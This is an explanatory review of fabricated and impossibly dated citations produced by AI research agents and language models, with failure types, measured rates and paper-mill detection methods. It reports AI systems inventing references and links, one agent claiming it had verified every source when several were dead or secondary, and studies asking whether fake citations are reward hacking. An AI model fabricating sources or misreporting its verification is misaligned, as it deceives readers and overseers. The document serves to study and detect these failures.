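# Fabricated and Impossibly Dated Citations as Evidence of Dishonesty in AI Research Agents

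## What a reference claims and how it can be false

A fabricated reference is a reference to a work that does not exist, whatever the cause. Human authors have produced them for decades, and language models now do too. So do research agents, the AI systems that plan an inquiry, run searches, open sources and write a report or paper over many steps. Agents also sometimes list works with dates that cannot be right, such as a publication year later than the report itself. Readers take reference lists as evidence, so false entries can do real harm. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York attorney was sanctioned for a brief that contained case citations invented by ChatGPT. A person who makes up a source usually looks dishonest. Whether the same judgment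 fits an AI agent depends on what a writer claims by citing a work and on how many innocent ways there are to get a citation wrong.

### One reference, three claims

Here is a constructed reference. The authors, the article and the journal are all inventions.

> Hallberg, M., and Osei, T. (2023). Citation drift in automated literature reviews. *Journal of Evidence Methods*, 14(2), 201–219. DOI 10.5555/jem-14-201.

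Suppose a report cites a journal article for the sentence "Automated reviews miscite one source in nine" and links to the article's page on the journal's site.

The authors and title identify the work. The journal, volume and pages tell readers where it was published, and the year tells them when. The DOI, or digital object identifier, is a registered string that should lead to the work even after the publisher moves the page. An arXiv number does the same for papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without journal review, and it begins with the year and month of posting. The web address is the weakest part because it gives only a location where someone once found a page or supposes one to be.

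A writer who cites the article claims that it exists, that it supports the sentence about one source in nine, and that the writer found or consulted it. The last of these, the provenance claim, is easy to miss because no field in the reference states it, but citation guides do. The Education University of Hong Kong's guide to the American Psychological Association's rules, *APA Style (7th edition)*, includes the instruction "Cite only works that you have read". Lund University's *Secondary sources* sets the same expectation. A writer who knows a work only through somebody else's account can write "as cited in", which, according to Himmelfarb Library's *APA Citation Style, 7th edition*, indicates that the writer has not read the original. A reference without those words implies that the writer has read it.

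Researchers often cite work they haven't read closely. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors about references in their own papers. Respondents said that 54% of the references had little or no influence on the work, and that they knew many of them no further than the abstract. Agents shouldn't be held to a standard that many researchers don't meet, so the provenance claim has to be only that the writer found the work, or a trustworthy record of it, and took the details from there.

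### How a reference goes wrong

The constructed example can fail in at least six ways.

| Failure | What has happened to Hallberg and Osei | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Nobody wrote the article | Existence, and with it the other two |
| Mixed reference | Two other people wrote an article with nearly this title, in another journal | Existence, as written |
| Wrong detail on a real work | The article exists but starts on page 211 | Usually none, since a reader still finds it |
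| Stale link | The article exists, but the journal rebuilt its site and the old address returns an error | None |
| Real work that does not support the claim | The article exists and reports one source in ninety | Support |
| Temporally impossible citation | The report that cites the 2023 article bears the date 2021 | Depends on which date is wrong |

The provenance claim can also be the only false one, as when a writer copies a reference from someone else's bibliography, every detail is right, and the article supports the sentence. Inspecting the reference can't reveal this.

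Good fabrications are hard to spot by eye. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a citation that an AI model generated for a 2025 study. The cited article is supposedly a review of single-session mental health treatments. The first author does publish on that subject, and the co-authors have written papers with the first author. The volume fits the year, the pages fit the volume, and the DOI starts like the journal's other DOIs. But the DOI doesn't resolve, and the article doesn't exist.

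A mixed reference is based on a particular real work but gets some of its details wrong. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts fabricated papers, told Naddaf and Quill that a dental journal article had cited him for a work he did not recognise. The title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a survey paper that cited the Self-Refine paper with the correct arXiv number but with an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the end of the title. A reader who checked only the number would miss these errors.

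Researchers differ on where to draw the line between a mixed reference and a wrong detail. İlter classifies an entry as an error if it still points to one identifiable work, even if the title is altered and a first name is changed. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test set for citation checkers, lists the omission of a single author as a type of hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, does not count omitted authors as hallucinations as long as everything present is correct. A published rate of "hallucinated citations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. A narrow rule, which counts fewer mistakes as hallucinations, is better for judging honesty, because a writer can accidentally leave out an author's name even with the paper at hand.

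Failure to find a cited work is also weaker evidence of fabrication than it may seem. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2018 article on hardware security that turned up only in other people's citations. They suspect it is an internal or restricted document. They still count it as a "ghost", which fits their definition of untraceable work but doesn't establish that anyone invented the article.

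Dead links have the same problem. Rao and colleagues look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. They call the link stale if the archive holds a copy from any date and hallucinated if it holds none. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies much the same test but treats an address with no copy as only probably invented, which is safer because no archive saves everything. Links also rot when no AI is involved. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a 2017 study of doctoral theses in which 23% of references had link rot.

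A reference can also cite a real work that does not support the claim. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, call this a quotation error, as distinct from a citation error such as a misspelt name. Some quotation errors are small, as when an author writes of "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Others are total, as when an author asserts that immediate memory survives in Korsakoff's syndrome and cites sources that never mention the syndrome. Across 46 studies and some 32,000 quotations, they estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, including 8.0% that were seriously wrong, and found no improvement since the 1980s. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, compared about 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences and found a "telephone effect", in which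 authors report an original paper less faithfully when they also cite an intermediate paper that misreports its result.

Unlike other false citations, a temporally impossible one can be detected without a search. Its dates contradict each other or the date of the citing document, so at least one of them must be false. Finding out which one is false, and why, takes more work. What most people would call the same paper can have two correct dates, such as 2022 for the preprint and 2024 for the journal version.

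### Agents, logs and the arithmetic of checking

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay compares a chatbot that answers from memory to a person who must cite papers without looking anything up. The chatbot also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. It cannot recall an article published the year after that date, but it can still write a plausible reference to one.

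A research agent has less excuse for a false reference. Rao and colleagues distinguish deep research agents, which retrieve and synthesize over many steps, from search-augmented models, which run a single query and answer. In their data, Google's agent gave 113 web addresses per question and OpenAI's gave 41, compared with 3 to 24 for the search-augmented models, and few readers will open 113 links by hand.

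The difference between human authors and agents that matters most for honesty is that an agent has a tool log, which records the searches it made and the pages it opened. Anyone with the log can use it to check the agent's provenance claim, while a human author's is almost impossible to check.

Automated checkers test whether a cited work exists, typically by querying a bibliographic database, which is a searchable index of publications such as Crossref or OpenAlex. A checker's recall is the share of bad references it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its false positive rate is the share of good references it flags.

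Suppose a checker screens 1,000 references, 20 of them bad, and flags 30, of which 15 are bad. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/30, or 50%. Half the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 15/980, about 1.5%. If only 2 in 1,000 references were bad, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 9%. Precision that low is tolerable if flags are used to request corrections, but not if they are used to accuse authors of making up sources. A lookup that times out should not count as either flagging or clearing a reference, which is why İlter records "not found" and "not checked" as separate outcomes.

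### Citation error before language models

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with an old warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, editor emeritus of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources behind superscript reference numbers are "occasionally even imaginary". By their own account, authors do not often cite papers they haven't read. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about 11% of respondents admitted to copying citations from another reference list without reading the papers.

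Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, found a way to estimate the answer without asking anybody. They took a famous physics paper with about 4,300 citations and counted the misprints in them. There were 196, but only 45 distinct ones, and a single wrong page number accounted for 78. Two people rarely make the same slip by chance, so a repeated misprint points to copying. Presume that whoever introduced a misprint had read the paper, and that whoever repeated one had not. The share of readers, R, is then the number of distinct misprints D over the total T:

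R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

That presumption is too kind, since people also introduce fresh misprints while copying. In the fuller model each new citer finds the paper through an earlier citation, consults the original with probability R, copies otherwise, and adds a new misprint with a small probability either way. With N total citations this gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22

and a correction for the finite number of citations lowers it to 0.17. Hence the much-repeated figure that only about 20% of citers read the original.

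The figure is often repeated without its assumptions. It counts as a "reader" anyone who consulted the paper or another trusted source for the details, which is close to the provenance claim and much weaker than having read the paper. The estimate also covers people who found a famous paper in someone else's reference list. In *Theory of citing* (2011), the same two researchers extended the count to twelve papers, with R ranging from 11% to 58%, and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of scientific citations. After allowing for authors who find a paper directly, they estimated that the share of readers for a whole physics journal was closer to a third.

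Chance is unlikely to explain the repeated misprints. A typical reference can be miscopied in more than fifty likely ways, so even a misprint with a one-in-fifty chance should appear only about 4 times among 196, but the most common one appeared 78 times. The researchers also addressed two other objections. Some authors repeat their own misprints, and accounting for this raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database had introduced 16 of the 88 misprints they checked against the original articles.

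Someone may copy a reference and still have read the paper. They concede that no rigorous proof excludes this and appeal to Occam's razor. A newer case suggests that this appeal rules out too much. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at AI conferences that cite a paper called AugMix under the same wrong title, and traced the likely source to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers and their reviews. An author could read AugMix closely, press the button, and repeat the error. A shared mistake shows that the citation details have a common origin, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the people citing the paper read it.

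Wholly fictitious works have also been cited. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing (2017) describes how Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics, noticed an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. The publisher had made it up to show authors the reference format, yet it had nearly 400 citations. ScienceAlert pointed out that the date was wrong too, since the phantom article was dated 2000 and the real journal with almost the same name first appeared in 2002. In *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), Harzing blamed sloppy writing and quality control, and possibly a bug in the referencing or proofing software.

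Every one of those citations was false in three ways: the work did not exist, it supported nothing, and nobody had consulted it. Most likely, though, authors forgot to delete template text, which is not a lie if lying requires someone who believes the claim to be false. An AI agent could produce the same entry through a similar mistake, or it could search for the article, find nothing and cite it anyway, with a log recording each step. The entry would look identical in both cases, so it is not enough to tell whether the agent was dishonest or only unreliable.

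## How AI research agents come to cite works that do not exist, and how often

The same fabricated reference can come from faulty memory or faulty notes. Most research concerns memory, because it is easy to switch off a model's search tools, ask for references and count the ones that don't exist. Agents have search tools, but they run on the same kind of model, which relies on memory more often than one might expect.

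### Writing a reference from memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far. References are easy to imitate this way because their parts come in a fixed order, the journal names are familiar, and one page range looks much like another. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted reference that is not based on any particular work.

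In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, for example, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. The model cited a nonexistent article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. Two of the surnames, the opening words of the title and the journal name seem to come from different real publications. The rest of the title and the numbers in the citation are fictitious.

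Niimi then had the model name five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were right in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). It began to improve at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced the record almost word for word. This is probably because reference lists, blog posts and course pages repeat the details of famous papers, so those details appear many times in the training text.

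Citation counts are only a stand-in for that repetition, and 100 references from one model is a small sample. But Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in *GhostCite*'s much larger benchmark. The references that recurred across runs were famous papers such as "U-Net", while invented ones tended to change.

Models also recall some parts of a reference more reliably than others. GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors most easily, journals and page numbers only for much-cited papers, and publication years hardly at all. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a similar result for authors but not for years. The models were given passages from published biomedical papers with one reference missing and asked for the full reference, without web search. When a model supplied a real title and an identifier that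 led to the same paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the others.

The two results on years are less contradictory than they look, because a working identifier is a sign of good recall. When the title was real but no identifier worked, the year was right only 65.0% of the time. A wrong year on a real paper is a common memory error, so an odd date may not be a sign of deceit.

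Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that models would make such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is true. Any model can serve as a judge of this kind: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. Test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random plausible errors, and let err_iiv be the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). If err is the share of false statements in what the model writes, then

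err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. The ratio is also small for references, because each paper has one correct entry and countless plausible wrong ones. So a model that can't tell real references from invented ones must often write invented ones.

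"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper's examples are birthdays, but much of a reference is equally arbitrary, since a model can't infer who a paper's third author was from its subject.

All this concerns models that try to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain why a model writes a reference when it could decline.

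### Training that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so even a small chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* was above one half. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for the first author's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

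In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested that account's prediction about references. The study used twelve saved versions of openly available models. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the rest had gone through one or more stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Each version answered 900 questions on case law, science and medicine under four prompts. Naboulsi estimated how many answers contained at least one citation that was fabricated or attached to a claim it didn't support.

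| | Plain question | Question plus a request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.04% | 0.77% |
| Post-trained models | 34.18% | 73.70% |

Asking for sources more than doubled the rate of bad answers in the post-trained models. Length explains only part of this increase. When a prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the rate was 28.4 percentage points lower than when it asked for sources, or 12.6 points lower under the scoring rules that Naboulsi registered in advance.

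The low figures for base models are weak evidence of reliability, because those models mostly didn't provide the citations requested. One base model cited something in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the post-trained version of the same model. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure but real works, where fabrication seems most likely, but that didn't happen.

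Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi considers whether fabricated citations are a case of it and concludes "possibly, but not proven". The models would produce the same numbers if they were simply obeying a request for two citations. Naboulsi does not claim that they meant to deceive. With one added line telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Research agents work under the opposite pressure, because their users want reports full of references.

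### Where an agent's search and notes go wrong

Search should prevent much of this fabrication, because a model can copy a reference from a database record instead of recalling it. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), language models chose references from records they were given, and even for the worst model, an average of only 1.2% of citations matched none of them. An agent has a harder task because it must find its own records and then preserve their details through several rounds of reading and rewriting.

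An agent that needs a source for the claim in the constructed example, that automated reviews miscite one source in nine, may not search at all. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ten biomedical search tools and a large set of unsolved research questions. DeepSeek-V4 answered 31.3% of the main set without using any tools. On a harder set, DeepSeek-V4 did this for 62% of questions and GLM-5.1 for 65%. Some of those answers were refusals, but in others the model recited from memory, as a chatbot would. Most of the identifiers that GLM-5.1 invented were clinical trial numbers that it gave "based on training knowledge".

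An agent that does search may still not get the whole source. A results page often shows only a title, a shortened author list and two lines of the abstract, and a paywall may hide the rest. The agent's notes may shorten this further, to something like "Hallberg 2023, one in nine". To format the reference list, the model then has to fill in the co-author, the volume and the DOI. If it does so from memory, the result is a mixed reference based on a real paper. Topaz and colleagues suggest that the search tool should supply the full record so that the model never has to complete one.

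An agent can also write a sentence first and look for a source afterwards. Wallat and others (2024), cited by Rao and colleagues, found that up to 57% of citations in systems with retrieval were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match. The document exists and may even support the sentence. If it does, the citation is false only in implying that the sentence came from that document.

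Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured mistakes at each stage of three leading open-source research systems that divide the work among several components. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One of the systems also has a reporter that drafts the chapters. An AI judge compared sampled sentences from each component with the input that component had received, so a component was not blamed for accurately repeating an error in its input. A sentence failed if the input did not support it, if it relied on material without a citation, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

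| Share of sampled output with a mistake | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copying snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summarising | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher, writing notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, drafting chapters | no such component | 61.6% | no such component |
| Orchestrator, assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

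Summarising a single document is fairly safe, but problems arise when an agent combines several. AI-Q's searcher, which summarises all of a query's results together, did far worse than the two searchers that summarise one page at a time. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with snippets from the original pages, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%.

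They also traced the errors in the final reports to their origin. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of them in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. In MS-Agent, nearly all the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and some final reports cited the system's internal note numbers instead of the sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, repeatedly attributed invented, precise statistics to sources that don't contain them. One chain of errors began when a searcher made up a claim, which the researcher and the orchestrator then passed on accurately. Honesty is hard to judge in that case, because the component that wrote the report did its own job correctly.

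These results come from 20 research tasks, with up to about 200 samples per component, and the AI judge agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a test sample. A more serious limit is that Hirsch and colleagues removed invented web addresses before tracing the errors, so the study shows only where unsupported and badly cited claims arise. Citations to non-existent works probably arise at the same points, wherever a model has to fill a gap in its notes, but the study doesn't show that.

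Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied whole reports in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* They built FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks with checklists, and used about 1,000 reports from existing agents to draw up DEFT, a list of 14 types of failure. The most common type, at 18.95% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent produces professional-looking terms, methods or references that have no basis. The next most common, at 16.30%, was failing to gather enough outside information, and agents that found little were more likely to make things up.

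The 18.95% is a share of failures and includes invented figures and methods as well as references, so it does not mean that a fifth of references are fabricated. The evidence also doesn't show that the fabrication was "strategic", because AI models and human experts sorted the failures by reading reports and records of the agents' runs, and didn't test whether an agent believed its statements were false. One case comes closer to the question of honesty because it involves a claim about the agent's own conduct, which a tool log could confirm or refute. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, a system listed 24 references, including several dead links and some reviews in place of original research, and insisted that it had verified every source.

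### How often models invent references from memory

The best-known early figures are from Walters and Wilder (2023), who asked ChatGPT for references on 42 topics. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to works that don't exist. Of the rest, 43% and 24%, respectively, had substantial errors such as a wrong volume or page number. These figures don't describe current agents, which run on newer models.

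Xu and colleagues ran a far larger test. They asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of papers in 40 fields of computer science, with 10, 20 or 30 papers per list. They extracted 331,809 references from the usable replies and compared each title with bibliographic databases and the web. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no title at least 90% similar to its own. Overall, 50.29% were invalid, ranging from 14.23% for DeepSeek's model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The rate was 50.92% for GPT-5 and 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers checked 400 of the references marked invalid by hand and confirmed 392. Because they compared only titles, a reference with a real title and invented authors would count as valid.

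The field mattered almost as much as the model. The average rate of invalid references ranged from 28.80% in computation and language to 80.19% in digital libraries. Grok 4 got every reference in artificial intelligence wrong, mostly by combining pieces of the example papers in the prompt, a cause particular to that case.

Xu and colleagues also found that the share of invalid references rose steadily with the stated year, from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. They conclude that models preferentially invent recent references. A simpler explanation is that the dates run up to and past the models' knowledge cutoffs, and that new papers haven't had time to collect the citations that help a model memorize them. Patchy indexing of new papers may slightly inflate the share for recent years, but only three of the 400 references in the hand check were real works that the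 databases covered poorly.

Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference. This is surprising, because models that choose from records in front of them very rarely make errors. Perhaps the models with search available often answered from memory anyway, as Jeong's agents did.

In the most recent of these tests, Topaz and colleagues examined 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that no index contained, and only 14.9% were correct in every field. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses gave such a title and 31.8% were correct in every field. These newer models may have done better partly because their training data extend to later dates. The passages may have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had been published, so there may be no real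 paper that fits the gap well.

### How often agents do

For agents with working search tools, the main evidence concerns web links. Rao and colleagues tested the links in reports that ten systems wrote on the same 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were "hallucinated", their term for dead links with no copy in the Wayback Machine. These ranges exclude 13 other systems, some for lack of usable data and three because all of their links appeared to be invented.

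Their main comparison found that 10.7% of links from the two deep research agents were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% from eight models that run a single search. The gap is statistically solid, but it is weak evidence about agents in general because Google's agent supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 links behind the 10.7% figure.

| System | Links tested | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
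| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Google's many-step agent did nearly three times as badly as its single-search version. OpenAI's agent did better than every single-search model in the test, so many-step research doesn't have to produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that long synthesis may blend the addresses of several pages into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI may allow its agent to cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't check either idea without access to the systems.

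How far to trust these percentages depends on the archive. Rao and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push the other way: a page that existed and that nobody archived looks the same as an invented one. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the archive holds a fraction *c* of the pages that once existed and have since died, and that no invented address has a copy by accident. If *d* is the share of dead links and *s* the share with an archived copy, then

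truly invented share = *d* − *s*/*c*

With full coverage (*c* = 1), this gives the published figures. At 80% coverage, the figure for Google's agent falls from 13.3% to 12.0%, and the figure for OpenAI's falls from 3.5% to about 1.9%. At 65% coverage, Google's is still 10.5%, but OpenAI's is zero, so every dead link in its reports could once have worked. Coverage may also be lower for the obscure pages that an agent with 113 links per report is likely to reach, which would narrow the gap between the two agents.

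Pages that existed and later went offline don't explain every system's dead links. Four of OpenAI's single-search models had about 110 dead links between them, and none had an archived copy. If many of those pages had ever existed, an archive with even modest coverage would have held some of them.

Other errors lower the count, as when an invented address happens to match an archived page. Rao and colleagues also exclude pages that block automated visitors, but when they opened a sample of those in a real browser, 99.7% were live, so the exclusion hides very few dead links. Their main test counts timeouts and most error codes as dead links, although some of those pages are live. The published rates are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low, though archive gaps tend to make them too high. Models that could check their own links cut the share of dead ones to below 1%.

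Of the 168,021 links from three newer models on a second set of questions, 8.22% were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These links came from the search tools' records rather than the models' text, so a dead link more probably reflects an outdated search index than a fabrication.

Jeong checked the identifiers that the three open-weight agents cited, mostly the numbers that the PubMed database gives to medical papers. Of 4,863 identifiers, about 35, or 0.7%, led to no record. The first count was more than ten times too high because the checking program treated a busy server as a missing paper. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 gave correct identifiers more than 99% of the time. 15.3% of GLM-5.1's identifiers didn't exist, but it cited so little that it hardly affects the total.

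Jeong presents the low rate as a difference between fields, because another 2026 study found that almost 54% of references in mathematical writing were fabricated. The search tools may explain the difference better than the field does, since a biomedical search returns a valid number that the agent can copy.

Agents often cited real papers that did not support their claims. In one case, an agent gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine and named the right trial, but the identifier it cited belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. An AI judge read the title and abstract for each of 4,649 citations to real papers and found that 15.9% did not support the claim. A second judge, from a different model family, put the rate at 10.6%, and a small check by human non-experts flagged fewer still, so the exact rate is uncertain. By either AI judge's estimate, an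 agent with good search tools cites a wrong paper more than ten times as often as a non-existent one, and a reader who only checks that the link leads to a real paper will miss the error.

### Why the rates cannot be put in one ranking

| Source | Task | What the percentage counts | Rate | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | References from memory | References to non-existent works | 55% and 18% | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
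| Xu and colleagues | Lists of papers by field | References whose title matches no known work | 14.23% to 94.93% | 13 models, December 2024 to September 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | One missing biomedical reference, no search | Responses whose title matches no indexed paper | 10.2% to 98.4% | 26 models, March 2023 to May 2026 |
| Naboulsi | Answers with citations on request | Answers with at least one bad citation | 73.70% | Post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 |
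| Rao and colleagues | Long research reports | Dead links with no archived copy | 13.3% and 3.5% | Google's and OpenAI's 2025 agents |
| Jeong | Biomedical questions with search tools | Identifiers that lead to no record | 0.7% | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 |

The percentages in this table measure different things, so a rate a hundred times lower does not mean that a model is a hundred times more reliable. If each reference in a list of 20 has a 1% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, then about 18% of such lists contain at least one fabrication. The same model could therefore have a rate of 1% in a study that counts fabricated references and 18% in a study that counts lists containing them.

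Even within a single study, the ranking of models can depend on whether fabrications are counted as a share of all responses or only of the references supplied. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0%. Opus would therefore suit a user who wants above all to avoid false references, but one who needs an answer every time would do better with Sonnet.

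At the published rates, a report from Google's agent contained about 15 apparently invented links, and one from OpenAI's contained between one and two. The counts differ about tenfold, although the rates differ less than fourfold, because Google's reports contained more links.

All of these figures describe models that were public by mid-2026, and most describe models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't give the exact rate for an agent built on a newer model. The older percentages may well be too high for current systems, since the 2026 models in the biomedical test did better than the rest. However, the models in that test could not use the search tools that agents rely on.

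## What investigations of paper mills and published papers have taught

Investigators were tracing manipulated references to dishonest people years before research agents existed. Much of that work concerned paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts, most of them fraudulent or plagiarized, and sell places on the author list. The name comes from "term-paper mills", which write essays for students, according to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*. More recently, researchers have searched millions of published papers for references to works that don't exist. Investigators who suspect a mill can look for a customer and a motive, but an agent has no customers to sell authorship to. Some of these methods are therefore useless on agents, while others work as well or better.

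### What a paper mill sells

Nobody knows how many published papers come from paper mills. *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Guerra-Tort and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that range from 1.5–2% of published articles to 11% of everything published in 2020. The mills' customers need a publication and can't or won't produce one. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) lists doctoral students who can't graduate without a paper, hospital doctors who need one for promotion, and researchers who want a stronger record before applying for a grant.

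Some mills also sell citations. Having many citations makes a researcher look accomplished, and a mill can supply them cheaply by inserting references to the customer's work in the other manuscripts it is producing. Without such references, the mill's own papers would attract few citations, because serious researchers have little reason to cite them.

A paper mill that sells citations has to cite real papers, whether or not they are relevant to the text, because citing a work that doesn't exist raises nobody's citation count. A language model that writes references without looking them up tends instead to cite works that fit the topic but don't exist. A mill's manuscripts can contain both kinds of bad reference, since the mill can also use a language model to write them.

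### Odd wording

Some mills hide plagiarism by putting copied text through software that swaps words for synonyms. The software doesn't recognise technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" can come out as "counterfeit consciousness". Investigators call these tortured phrases. The Problematic Paper Screener, a website by Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov, searches the literature for known examples and lists the papers that contain them.

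A tortured phrase is good evidence that software reworded the text, because no expert would write it, but it is weak evidence that the data or the references are false. Searching for these phrases also works only when the software rewords text clumsily. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a set of plagiarized preprints that read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the originals, and a fluent rewrite like that may contain no tortured phrases.

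The phrase lists are therefore no use on research agents, which write standard terminology. It is still somewhat useful to learn which patterns a generator tends to produce and look for those. Xu and colleagues found a 2025 conference paper with a very generic reference, citing "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". İlter found the same two invented co-authors on two different entries in one bibliography, along with an author called "The AI Guy". *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) shows a reference whose suspiciously neat arXiv number, 2402.12345, belongs to a different paper, and another that still contains the words "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024".

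Naddaf and Quill describe how Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checks to publishers, had two AI models write 20,000 papers and recorded the citation errors the models made most often. The company then scored more than 4,000 real publications from 2025, partly on how closely their errors resembled those of the models. Journalists at *Nature* checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand and confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The references in 22 were genuine. The journalists could not reach a verdict on the other 13, in some cases because the publications cited regional journals in languages other than English.

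The score was therefore wrong at least a fifth of the time even at the top of the list, where it should be most accurate. *Nature* also extrapolated from the 65 papers to estimate that more than 110,000 publications in 2025 had invalid references. The true figure is probably higher, since nobody hand-checked the few hundred other publications that the tool flagged as risky.

### References that only the metadata contain

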